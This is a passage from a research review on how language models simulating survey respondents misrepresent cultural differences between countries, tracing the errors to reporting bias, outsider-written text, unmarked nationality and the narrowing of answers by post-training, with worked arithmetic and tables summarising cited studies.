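Text mentions unusual things too often and common things too rarely, which researchers call reporting bias. For example, motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but the news mentions plane crashes far more (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013, cited in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, 2022). *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text is a worse guide to colour for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. People who learn from words alone have the same problem. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about animals' usual colours match the poor information in what sighted people say.

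Writing about a country can leave out what is ordinary. News tends to cover what is rare within the country, while travel guides tend to cover what is common there but rare elsewhere.

Suppose 30% of people in country A and 10% in country B have a certain habit, and news writers mention people with the habit four times as readily as people without it. Then 63% of the people in news about A have the habit, and 31% of those in news about B. The gap between the countries grows from 20 points to 32, a gap ratio (b) of 1.6. The news also shows more variety within each country than there is, because it over-represents people with the habit, who are a minority in both. The spread ratio (w) is 1.05 for A and 1.54 for B.

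News can even reverse a difference. Suppose 40% of people in A have the habit, which makes them the minority there, and 60% of people in B have it. If news reports mention people in the minority four times as readily as people in the majority, those with the habit make up 73% of the people mentioned in A and 27% in B.

Travel guides would mention the habit more readily in A, where it is relatively common, and its absence more readily in B. With the original shares and the same factor of four, 63% of the people in text about A have the habit and 3% of those in text about B, so the gap between A and B triples. The spread ratio is again 1.05 for A, but only 0.54 for B. This resembles Bordalo and colleagues' theory of stereotypes, except that the distortion is in the text rather than in memory.

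Reporting bias can exaggerate only the differences that people write about. On other topics, a model has little information to distinguish countries, so its gap ratio and pattern accuracy should both be low. The norms study partly fits this explanation, since models ranked societies fairly well on kissing and flirting. But most of the gaps were too small, which reporting bias alone cannot explain.

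A model may give little weight to what it has read about a particular country. Suppose its answer is a weighted average of the text about that country and a general answer for people anywhere. If the text doubles the differences between countries but gets only a quarter of the weight, b is 2 × 0.25, or 0.5, so the model makes the countries too similar even though the text exaggerates their differences.

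A model doesn't have to copy reporting bias either. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested large models such as GPT-3 on the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. A model trained on survey reports might likewise estimate correctly how common a habit is, regardless of what the news covers.

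### Descriptions by outsiders

When a Nigerian writes about her own life, she adds one person's experience to the training text, whereas a foreign journalist who writes that Nigerians are optimistic is describing millions of people at once.

In the World Values Survey, life satisfaction in Nigeria has a mean of 5.58 and a standard deviation of 2.70. Suppose Nigerians wrote 30% of the relevant passages, and these match the survey. Foreigners wrote the other 70%, about the typical Nigerian, and their estimates have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Together, the passages would have a mean of about 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.85, so w would be 0.68.

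The effect on the gap between Nigeria and another country depends on what foreigners believe about both. Pattern accuracy should suffer if those beliefs are as inaccurate as people's beliefs about their own nations were in Terracciano and colleagues' study. Given that study's findings, a Nigerian who generalises about Nigerians may mislead a model as much as a foreigner does.

Some answers sound like an outsider's description. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Bulté and Rigouts Terryn report that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, answering as a Dutch person, described its ideal job as running bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields, and that Llama 3.1, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade". They also cite Kharchenko and colleagues' suggestion that models learn about other cultures largely through English, and therefore from an outsider's perspective. In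 *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), Wang, Hunt and colleagues similarly link uniform answers to outsiders' expectations in online text, but their experiment does not test this. Testing it would require measuring how much of the text about a country comes from outsiders.

### Unmarked nationality

Angelina Wang and colleagues point out that writers seldom state their identity. This applies to nationality too, so a country's people may write a great deal without much effect on how models portray them. For example, if 20 of 1,000 posts by Nigerians mention the writer's nationality, and 180 passages by other people use the word "Nigerian", then Nigerians wrote only a tenth of the texts containing that word. The other 980 posts also contain Nigerians' opinions, but a model can't easily connect them to the word, so they mostly affect its answers for people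 in general.

The 20 labelled posts are not a representative sample either. People tend to mention their nationality when it matters to the discussion, for instance when they explain their country to foreigners. A prompt that names a nationality may therefore lead the model to imitate how people talk about the group rather than how its members usually talk. If so, the errors should be much the same as those from outsiders' descriptions, but other signs of where a writer comes from, such as a language or a personal name, should produce better answers than naming the group. Names usually did produce better answers for Black Americans in an experiment by Angelina Wang and colleagues.

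| Feature of the text | Gap ratio | Spread ratio | Pattern accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News about rare behaviour | above 1 if the same behaviour is rare in both countries | usually above 1 | poor where opinion is evenly divided |
| Attention to what sets a country apart | above 1 on much-discussed topics, low on others | above or below 1, depending on the country | good on much-discussed topics, poor on others |
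| Descriptions by outsiders | above or below 1, depending on their beliefs | below 1 | no better than their beliefs |
| Unmarked nationality | above or below 1 when the prompt names the country, closer to 1 in its language | below 1 when the prompt names the country, closer to 1 in its language | better in the country's language |

These predictions assume that a model reproduces the text faithfully and gives full weight to what it has read about each country.

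### A country's name or its language

Prompting in different languages is a convenient way to test the last prediction, because nearly everyone who writes in Japanese is from Japan. If the main problem is that the training text doesn't identify its writers' nationality, a question in Japanese should bring out Japanese views better than an English prompt that names Japan.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested this with ten models, most of them from 2024, and eleven countries, each paired with one language. They used 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from a survey by the organisational psychologist Geert Hofstede, which yields scores on six cultural dimensions. Some prompts used the local language and asked for the perspective of "a human". Others named a nationality, in the local language or in English. The table shows the correlation across countries between the models' scores and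 the published scores on four of the dimensions, averaged over the ten models.

| Dimension | Local language, no nationality | Local language and nationality | English and nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Drive for achievement | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Contrary to the prediction, naming the nationality helped more than writing the prompt in the language, and doing both was no better overall than naming the nationality in English. The comparison may understate how much language helps, though, because a model told to answer as "a human" may try to speak for humanity rather than for people who share the language of the prompt.

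English may also have had an advantage on these dimensions. Hofstede's country scores are public and popular in management teaching, so the models' training text may have included the claim that Americans score high on individualism. If so, text about a group can improve pattern accuracy, at least where researchers have measured the differences and others have repeated the findings.

On the World Values Survey questions, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also measured how much the country averages vary, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. Averaged across questions, this was 0.21 for people, 0.16 for models prompted only in the local language, 0.18 for models given a nationality in English, and 0.20 for models given both. These similar averages combine errors in opposite directions. With a nationality in English, the models varied less than people on whether homosexuality is justifiable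 (0.29 against 0.59) and on abortion (0.18 against 0.45), but about twice as much on three of the qualities that adults might encourage in children.

The figures for homosexuality somewhat overstate the shortfall, because the models gave high ratings in most settings and dividing by a larger mean makes the same spread look smaller. Still, sexuality and abortion are among the cultural differences people write about most, so reporting bias should have led the models to exaggerate these gaps. All ten models had been through post-training, which may have narrowed the gaps.

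A more recent study, *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026), varied only the language of its questions. It asked GPT-4o mini how justifiable 13 acts are, in the languages that the World Values Survey and its European counterpart had used in each country. The answers differed between languages, but matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, answers in all languages clustered near Western opinion, so they showed smaller differences between Western and other countries than the surveys had.

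Political violence was an exception. People in almost every country reject it, but the model's answers varied widely between languages. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on how the model interprets the term, including how severe it takes the violence to be. These differences may therefore come from the meaning of a word rather than from any belief about a country.

The study's design explains some of the shrinkage. Vicario and colleagues weighted each country's languages by their share of the survey interviews, so countries surveyed only in Spanish, such as Argentina and Mexico, necessarily got identical results. English made up 86% of the weight for Kenya and all of it for Australia, so the two countries' results could differ by only 14% of the gap between the model's Swahili and English answers. The weighting can't explain why countries with their own languages, such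 as Turkey and Indonesia, also converged.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models, including newer ones such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on moral dilemmas that speakers of six languages had also judged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Hindi speakers may agree less with one another, which would make their majority view harder to predict, but asking a question in Hindi clearly does not reliably get a model to answer as Hindi speakers would.

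A simpler reason why local languages may not help is that models can be worse at recognising local names in them. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, had models pick out the names of places, people and dishes from the same passages in Arabic and English. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B recognised 81% of Arab place names and 96% of Western ones. In English, it recognised 99% of the Arab names and nearly all the Western ones.

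Many Arab names, such as that of the dish makloube ("flipped"), are also ordinary Arabic words, whereas Western names in Arabic script rarely have a second meaning. Models did worst on some of the most frequent names, so the problem was not a shortage of text. A model can therefore answer poorly in Arabic because it has difficulty with the language, even if its training text describes Arab life well.

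### Tracing answers to documents

Researchers can't tell from a model's outputs alone which documents influenced it, but some developers publish their training text. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied OLMo-7B, an open base model. For each of 110 cultures, they had it complete sentences about what a neighbour from that culture probably likes to eat or is probably wearing, 300 times per topic. They then searched the training text for documents that link each food or clothing item to the culture.

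About 79% of food answers and 91% of clothing answers were items the model gave for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken, rice and jeans. Items with a distinctive link to the culture in the training text made up about 4% of food answers and 1% of clothing answers. The share for food was 42% for Mexico and zero for Trinidad. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more distinctive items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing.

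The model also attributed items from one culture to another, such as kimonos to Koreans. Most of these items came from well-covered cultures. For food, the model attributed more of them to cultures with less coverage, which would make neighbouring countries look alike and lower pattern accuracy.

So a model can give very similar answers for different cultures before any post-training. This suggests that general patterns outweigh culture-specific text, as in the weighted average above. A model that only repeated what sets each culture apart would always say that Japanese neighbours eat miso soup. But Li and colleagues did not compare the answers with what people eat and wear, and "rice" is often correct. They also used a method that identifies items that stand out for a few cultures, so it would miss a real link between a food and 20 countries.

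Farid and colleagues traced answers to moral dilemmas with *OLMoTrace* (2025), a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training text. The matching documents were mostly in the language of the answer (97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish), as expected, since a Chinese phrase can match only a text that contains Chinese. More informatively, the sources for Chinese, Hindi and Russian answers came mainly from the corresponding cultural regions.

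Farid and colleagues also found that the reasoning was similar across languages, focusing on consequences in five of the six. They conclude that local sources do not produce local moral reasoning. But they analysed the reasoning of Qwen3.5 27B and traced the sources of OLMo 2 32B, so the conclusion combines results from two models. Only about 3% of the words in the English answers matched a training document, and they warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer.

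### Changing the text

An older study, *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), did vary the training text. The researchers collected Arabic sentences from X in which only an Arab name, dish or other item would fit, and checked whether models assigned a higher probability to a Western one. On average, the models did so in 40–65% of comparisons. Even models trained only on Arabic often did.

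To find out why, Naous and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six collections of Arabic text. These very simple models predict a word from counts of four-word sequences. Arabic Wikipedia produced the strongest preference for Western items, followed by international news and general web pages. Local news and posts from X produced the weakest. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, and some Arabic web pages may be machine translations from English. Arabic text is therefore not always about Arab life, which is another reason prompt language is an imperfect test.

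The experiment shows that the choice of training text can change a model's cultural preferences. The test sentences came from X, which may have favoured the model trained on posts from X, but this doesn't explain the good result for local news. The experiment dealt with names and objects, and its models are too simple to answer a survey as a Nigerian or a Swede.

No comparable experiment has tested how reporting bias, outsiders' descriptions or unmarked nationality affect survey answers. The evidence for all three comes from what models produce and from correlations with their training text. Researchers could test outsiders' influence directly by training two otherwise identical models, one of them without the passages in which foreigners describe Nigerians. If those passages cause flattening, the spread ratio for Nigeria should be higher in the model trained without them. If they are also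 the main source on Nigeria, that model's answers should be closer to the default profile, making Nigeria look less distinctive.

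## How instruction and preference training change the answers

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, could narrow the range of a model's answers even if the text it first learned from were a fair sample of humanity. The most direct way to test this is to ask the same model the same questions before and after each stage of post-training.

### One model followed through its training

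Ziaei tested Llama 3.1 70B and the three Tulu 3 versions built on it. The test used 10,000 pairs, each matching a World Values Survey respondent from one of 12 countries with one of six questions. The questions covered the importance of family, men as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable. Five of the countries are Western (Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States). The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

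| Version | Answers that match the real person's | Spread ratio, all | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference tuning | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-tuned version, trained further on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

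Instruction tuning halved the spread and raised accuracy by less than a point. The gap between Western and non-Western countries appeared at the same stage, and later stages changed little.

Some of the drop may come from the prompt, since only the base model received an unfinished document. But every country's prompts changed in the same way, so this doesn't readily explain why non-Western countries lost more. The developer's choices matter too. Meta's chat version of the same base model had a spread ratio of 0.71. The difference between the two groups of countries was at most 0.08 for Qwen 3.5 9B, compared with at least 0.20 for every other chat model that Ziaei tested.

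Ziaei then trained the preference-tuned version on 100,000 real answers to 15 other survey questions. Each example presented the respondent's own answer as better than a different answer from someone else. The resulting model was the most accurate of the 16 in the study, but its simulated Nigerians' answers had only 11% of the spread of real Nigerians' answers. The figure was 16% for Ethiopia, 25% for Kenya, 28% for Indonesia and 33% for Bangladesh, compared with 70–87% for the Western countries.

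Non-Western countries may lose more variation because the training text covers them less, but the results by country suggest another reason. The model most often matched the real answer in Indonesia, Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Nigeria, and all four are among the five countries with the least spread. People there may agree more on these six questions. If so, a model that leans towards the most common answer will often be right and also lose most of the variation. Kenya doesn't fit this explanation, because the model did poorly there on both measures.

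A ratio near 0.8 is also less good than it looks. To measure how much of the real variation the profiles could explain, Ziaei estimated the spread ratio of a model that gave each profile the average answer of real people who share it. That ratio was about 0.31. The survey-trained model fell below 0.31 for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it lost even variation that the profiles can explain.

For Australia, the profiles support a ratio of 0.35, but the model's was 0.79. At temperature zero, all of this spread comes from differences between profiles. Part of the excess is unavoidable because the model must choose a whole number, while an average can fall between two. The model still probably exaggerated how much Australians with different profiles disagree, and it showed no disagreement among those with the same profile.

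### Is the base model's extra spread diversity or noise?

The same reasoning applies to the base model, which also ran at temperature zero. Its ratio of 1.22 is about four times what the profiles can explain, so small differences between profiles must often have changed its answers for no good reason. Its average error was also larger than that of any Tulu version. Most of the excess is therefore noise, even though it brought the overall distributions closer to the human ones.

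A larger comparison seems more favourable to base models. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combined 20 datasets of human answers and compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. A score of 100 means a model reproduced the human distribution exactly, and 0 means it did no better than giving every option an equal share. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divided questions tuning lowered it. On a question with two options, tuning would stop helping at a split of about 76 to 24.

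The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of tuning was −0.94, but this is based on averages over groups of questions, and individual questions probably scatter much more.

But a base model that knows nothing about a question and spreads its probability evenly will also do well when people are evenly divided. The study also measured the two kinds of model differently, reading the base models' probabilities directly but asking the tuned models to state percentages. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning subtracted 1.74 points by narrowing the models' distributions and added 6.46 points in other ways, probably because tuned models follow instructions better.

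*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) comes closer to separating information from noise. It compared models' judgments on a five-point scale with those of particular groups of people, with and without a description of the group in the prompt. The description brought base models closer to the group's judgments, but on average it did not help instruction-tuned models. The study ruled out the possibility that base models gained only because flat predictions overlap with any distribution. A base model's response to the description therefore contains some information about the group, along with noise.

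Post-training can remove both errors and good alternatives. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used tasks with checkable answers to measure how much of the lost variety consisted of errors. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct replies, so most of the lost variety was in good answers. On a set of short programming problems, the figure was 38%. Researchers cannot divide the loss this way for opinion questions, which have no correct answers.

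### What each kind of training rewards

Cross-entropy, the loss function used in supervised training, is lowest when the model reproduces the whole distribution of answers. Ziaei argues that it pushes a model towards the average answer for each profile and so compresses variety, but that is true of a different loss, squared error. If half of a group answers 1 and half answers 10, squared error is lowest when the model answers 5.5, which nobody chose, while cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives 1 and 10 half the time each.

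Instruction tuning uses this loss, so the narrowing more likely comes from the examples. Each request usually comes with one good reply, and a few people or models may have written most of them. A model that learns perfectly from such examples learns to give one kind of answer.

Karouzos and colleagues found signs that instruction and preference training make a model's answers less varied. They studied Olmo 3, an open model that its developers trained in several ways from the same base, and measured how much 16 replies to the same request differed in meaning. One version, trained on the worked reasoning of two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised training. Another, trained on a wider range of sources, lost 38% at that stage and another 23 percentage points in preference tuning. Both ended with little more than a third of the original diversity. Versions that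 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the second version began supervised training from a copy of the first. It still suggests that the stage at which a model loses variety depends on the training data, so Tulu may not be typical in losing it during instruction tuning.

If the training examples contain disagreement, supervised training should be able to teach it. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), models fine-tuned on earlier survey answers got better at predicting which new questions would divide people most, but not at predicting average answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' answers can be too varied as well as too uniform, depending on the model and the data.

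In Ziaei's study, supervised training on survey answers lowered the spread ratio of Qwen 3.5 9B only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68, while raising its accuracy from 38.4% to 52.9%. Ziaei tested the trained model only at temperature zero, which always returns the most likely answer, so the model may have learned more of the distribution than its answers show.

Rewarding a model for matching individual people has a different effect. Suppose 60% of a group says yes and the model says yes with probability p. The chance of a match is

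0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is highest when p is 1. A model that always says yes matches 60% of people, while one that reproduces the real split matches only 52%. The reward therefore favours the less faithful simulation.

Ziaei tried two rewards on Qwen 3.5 9B. The first gave a full point for an exact match and penalized a miss according to its distance from the real answer. It had little effect: accuracy went from 38.4% to 38.6% and the spread ratio from 0.73 to 0.70. Ziaei argues that the reward provides no stable direction because people with the same profile give different answers. But some answers still earn more than others on average, so the signal may just have been too noisy for a single pass over 50,000 examples.

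The second reward was meant to teach the model the distribution of answers. An answer scored higher if it was more common among people in the same country, and the most common answer received a full point. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, but the spread ratio fell to 0.21, and the model gave the same answer about the importance of family to every profile within a country.

If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, yes earns 1 point and no earns 0.67. A model that always says yes therefore averages 1 point, while one that reproduces the split averages 0.87. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising the average reward itself drives a model towards a single outcome. To teach a model a distribution of answers, the reward has to depend on how often it gives each answer, as well as on the answer itself.

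### How preference training raises probabilities to a power

Preference training usually balances two aims. The model should earn a high reward, r, but it should not drift far from the model it started as. If π is the trained model's probability for an answer and π_ref the starting model's, training tries to maximise

Σ π r − β Σ π ln(π ÷ π_ref)

where β (beta) sets the penalty for drift. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. At the maximum, no small shift of probability from one answer to another can improve the total, so for every answer

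ln π = ln π_ref + r ÷ β + constant

Taking exponentials gives π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). This formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, ask what happens if the people who judge replies also like typical text. They assume that the reward includes a term α ln π_ref, which is larger for answers that the starting model finds more probable. Substituting it into the solution gives

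π ∝ π_ref^γ · exp(r_true/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

and r_true is the reward for everything except typicality. If two answers are equally good in other respects, as two honest answers to a survey should be, only the power γ (gamma) matters. It is above 1 whenever judges favour typical text at all.

Suppose γ is 3 and the starting model's probability of answering yes for each country matches the share of people there who say yes. For a country where 60% say yes, the cubes of 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.216 and 0.064. Since 0.216 is 77% of their sum, the trained model answers yes with a probability of 77%. The table applies the same calculation to two pairs of countries, where the real shares in each pair differ by 20 percentage points.

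| Real shares saying yes | Shares after training | Real gap | Gap after training | Spread ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 77% and 23% | 20 points | 54 points | 0.86 and 0.86 |
| 90% and 70% | 99.9% and 93% | 20 points | 7 points | 0.12 and 0.57 |

The same training nearly triples the first gap, removes most of the second, and reduces variety in all four countries. Raising the probabilities to the power of 3 and rescaling them to sum to 1 multiplies the log odds by 3. This shifts opinion a lot when it is almost evenly split, but only a little when it is near 0% or 100%. Small gaps therefore widen when the majority is below about 70% and shrink when it is above that.

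The share of variation that nationality explains also rises for the first pair, from 4% to 29%, and falls for the second, from 6% to less than 4%. Researchers testing the same model with different questions could therefore find either that national differences are exaggerated or that they have almost disappeared.

Going by the spread ratios, training could also flatten some countries more than others even without a shortage of text about them. A country with a majority of 90% keeps 12% of its spread, while one with a majority of 60% keeps 86%. This would fit the results for Nigeria, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Bangladesh. But Ziaei did not report the gaps between countries at each stage of training, so we can't tell from the study whether they widened or shrank.

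With more than two options, raising the shares to a power above 1 still concentrates the answers on the most popular ones, but the standard deviation can rise. Suppose 40% of people choose 1, 20% choose 2 and 40% choose 3. Cubing these shares and rescaling them to total 100% cuts the middle option to 6% and gives a spread ratio of 1.08. The simulated country then has fewer moderates than the real one and looks more polarised.

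### Preference pairs from honest answers

Sharpening doesn't require judges with a taste for typical text. In Ziaei's survey training, every preferred answer was a real person's own. Suppose a question has two options and 60% of people with a certain profile say yes. Yes then wins 60% of the pairs, and the difference in reward that fits this result is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4). The solution above divides rewards by β, which Ziaei set at 0.05, so training aims to multiply the model's starting odds by

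(0.6 ÷ 0.4)²⁰ ≈ 3,300

Even a split of 55 to 45 gives a factor of about 55. One pass over the data won't take a model all the way to these values, but it pushes the model towards near-unanimity even though the training answers are divided. By the same formula, a model that started with even odds would reproduce the real split only if β were 1.

This may explain why raising the temperature did not restore the lost spread. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 3 would exactly undo raising the probabilities to the power of 3. Ziaei tried temperatures only up to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In the survey-trained Tulu model, 3.7% of answers changed, and the spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. In Qwen 3.5 9B after the same kind of preference training, 7.1% changed and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but the distributions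 came no closer to the human ones. The narrow spread therefore came from the models' probabilities, not from always choosing the likeliest answer.

Temperatures above 1 might recover more variety, but only up to a point. Jang and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on prompts where every option should be equally likely. More than 94% of calls returned the same option, and for some prompts the odds in its favor were more than a million to one (a lead of over 14 units on a natural-log scale). A temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

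### Do judges reward typical text?

Zhang and colleagues tested their assumption on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same request and had the same correctness rating, then measured each reply's probability under two large base models. The more probable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in probability raised the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42–47%.

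They also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred reply was the more probable one in about 52–62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model, so the bias is widespread but often weak. In one dataset, GPT-4 made the judgments instead of people.

Judges may have preferred more probable replies because they were better written. Two equally correct replies can still differ in clarity and organisation, and those qualities may happen to make text more predictable. The size of the power implied by these estimates is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average probability per token of whole replies, while a survey answer is a single number. The power of 3 in the example is only an illustration.

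The Tulu results count against typicality bias as a general explanation of flattening. Preference tuning should have narrowed the answers further, but the spread ratio rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.64. Most preference data concerns requests for help or information, so the bias may not affect which number a model picks on a survey scale. It could still contribute to flattening in models such as the second version of Olmo 3, which lost much of its diversity in preference tuning.

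### A pull towards approved answers

Post-training can also favour answers that sound respectable, whether or not they are common. In the formula for preference training, the approved answer gets a higher reward in every country. Suppose this multiplies the odds of that answer by 10. If 60% of people in one country and 90% in another choose it, the model's shares become 94% and 99%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 5. If only 5% and 20% choose it, the model's shares become 34% and 71%, and the gap grows from 15 points to 37. Like sharpening, this can erase differences or exaggerate them, but it always moves the model's answers for each country towards the approved one, even when most people there reject it.

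Asked whether wife-beating is justifiable, the survey-trained Tulu model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 profiles in the 11 countries where the survey included the question, as did GPT-4o. Ziaei attributes this to a preference signal that reinforces the socially desirable answer. But 79% of the real respondents also gave this answer, so the result doesn't show whether Tulu gave it because it was socially desirable or because it was the most common.

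The survey training probably did not teach approval itself, because its preferred answers came from real people and concerned other questions. This kind of training also does not always lead to unanimity. Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on similar pairs, kept a spread ratio of 1.02 on wife-beating, though it matched only 63% of respondents.

A better test compares how often models and people choose the socially approved answer. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three instruction-tuned models answer as 5,441 Americans and compared the results with the 2020 American National Election Studies. For each of nine questions, they labelled one end of the range of answers as more socially desirable, such as higher government spending to help people pay for health insurance. They measured how much closer the simulated answers were to that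 end than the real ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B.

On all nine questions, however, the desirable answer was also the more left-wing one, so the models may have favoured it for being left-wing, for being desirable, or for both reasons. The two questions that divide left and right least test this better, but gave mixed results. Llama 3.1 70B leaned strongly towards the desirable answer on drug addiction but hardly at all on gender roles, where GPT-4.1-mini leaned the other way. On same-sex marriage, Llama 3.1 70B chose the approving answer less often than real Americans did. The study also included no base models, so it cannot show that post-training caused the models to lean towards desirable answers.

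In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) compared base models with tuned ones. In one experiment, about 500 people in Germany read descriptions of applicants for a flat and rated how likely they would be, as landlords, to invite each one to a viewing. The researchers gave the same descriptions to eleven models, without assigning them a profile. The table shows how each characteristic changed the rating on a five-point scale. The comparison is with a man who is not transgender, except in the last row, where it is with a heterosexual applicant.

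| Applicant | People | Llama 3.1 70B, base | Llama 3.1 70B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| transgender woman | −0.21 | −0.18 | +0.05 |
| transgender man | −0.20 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| homosexual | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0.00 |

The base model's prejudices were very close to those of humans, and tuning removed or reversed them. That change is desirable in a model that helps landlords, but not in one that simulates them. Results for the other model families were less clear. The base version of Mistral 7B already favoured transgender applicants, and no characteristic had much effect on the smaller Llama base model's answers. Base models also gave many unusable answers, so their results rest on less data.

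Weeber and colleagues suggest that explicit words such as "trans" trigger answers learned in post-training. In support of this, the tuned models still showed stereotypes in two less direct tests. For example, when they continued the openings of Wikipedia articles, their text was more often toxic about African Americans than about European Americans. In another experiment, Germans felt more distant from people from mainly Muslim countries, while some models rated Syrians more favourably than Poles or Ukrainians. Such a model could also reverse Germans' real attitudes when simulating them, although this experiment did not test simulated answers.

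Models can recognise which answers look good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine instruction-following models a personality questionnaire twice, first asking them to answer honestly and then to make a good impression. The answers shifted strongly towards desirable traits the second time. Because the models made this shift on request, it doesn't show how far their supposedly honest answers had already moved towards approved ones.

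## Attempts at repair and what they show about causes

Repairs can help test what causes these errors. If post-training hides a model's information about disagreement without erasing it, a repair that adds little new information should bring the variety back. A repair that restores variety within countries but leaves the differences between countries wrong suggests that the two errors have different causes. But a repair can correct an error without showing what caused it, so it matters what each repair adds and where researchers tested it.

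### Why stating a distribution works

The easiest repair, which needs no new data, is to ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option instead of what one person would answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared this with two kinds of sampling. GPT-4's stated percentages were on average 0.23 from the real ones in total variation distance. When it wrote out 30 individual answers in one reply, the distance was 0.28. The probabilities it gave for a single answer were 0.55 away, which is worse than treating every option as equally likely (0.36).

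The likely reason is that post-training makes a model favour its most probable reply. If 70% of a group say yes, the most probable single answer is "yes", and a model that always gives it shows no disagreement. If the model is asked to describe the group instead, the most probable reply is "70% yes, 30% no", which includes the disagreement. A model that writes 30 answers in one reply shows an intermediate amount of disagreement, because it can take its earlier answers into account.

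Jang and colleagues found the same split when they put the target distribution in the prompt. GPT-4o, told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, described the distribution correctly but answered A in all 200 calls. They also measured how post-training had changed the weights of a smaller model, Qwen2.5, and added different amounts of that change to the base model. The distance from the target rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125%. They used the same prompt throughout, which avoids the flaw in Ziaei's comparison of training stages.

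So a model can have information about variety that its single answers don't show. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that for a large fraction of questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one to which the model gave the highest probability when answering. Sharpening the stated percentages by raising them to a power would not change which answer is most likely, so sharpening alone can't explain the difference.

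The percentages that models state are not especially accurate either. On American opinions and tastes in books, GPT-4's percentages were 0.20 from the real ones, while crowd workers' guesses were 0.25 away. Asking for percentages also doesn't reliably correct the differences between groups. In Chen and colleagues' study, asking for probabilities brought the overall distributions closer to the human ones, but group membership still explained too much of the variation in answers.

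Which method works better also depends on training. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models state distributions more accurately than they sample them, while models fine-tuned on behavioural data tend to do the reverse.

Role-play may hide information about national averages too. Wedgwood and colleagues found that prediction did better than role-play in all 13 combinations of language and country for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

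### Widening the answers without moving the average

Abels and colleagues repaired the average and the variety of models' answers in separate steps. They rewrote real World Values Survey respondents' answers to the ten questions used to draw the map of world values as sentences beginning with "You". Twelve models then answered 35 other questions as each person. The test covered ten places, most at the edges of the map, such as Japan, Ghana and Jordan.

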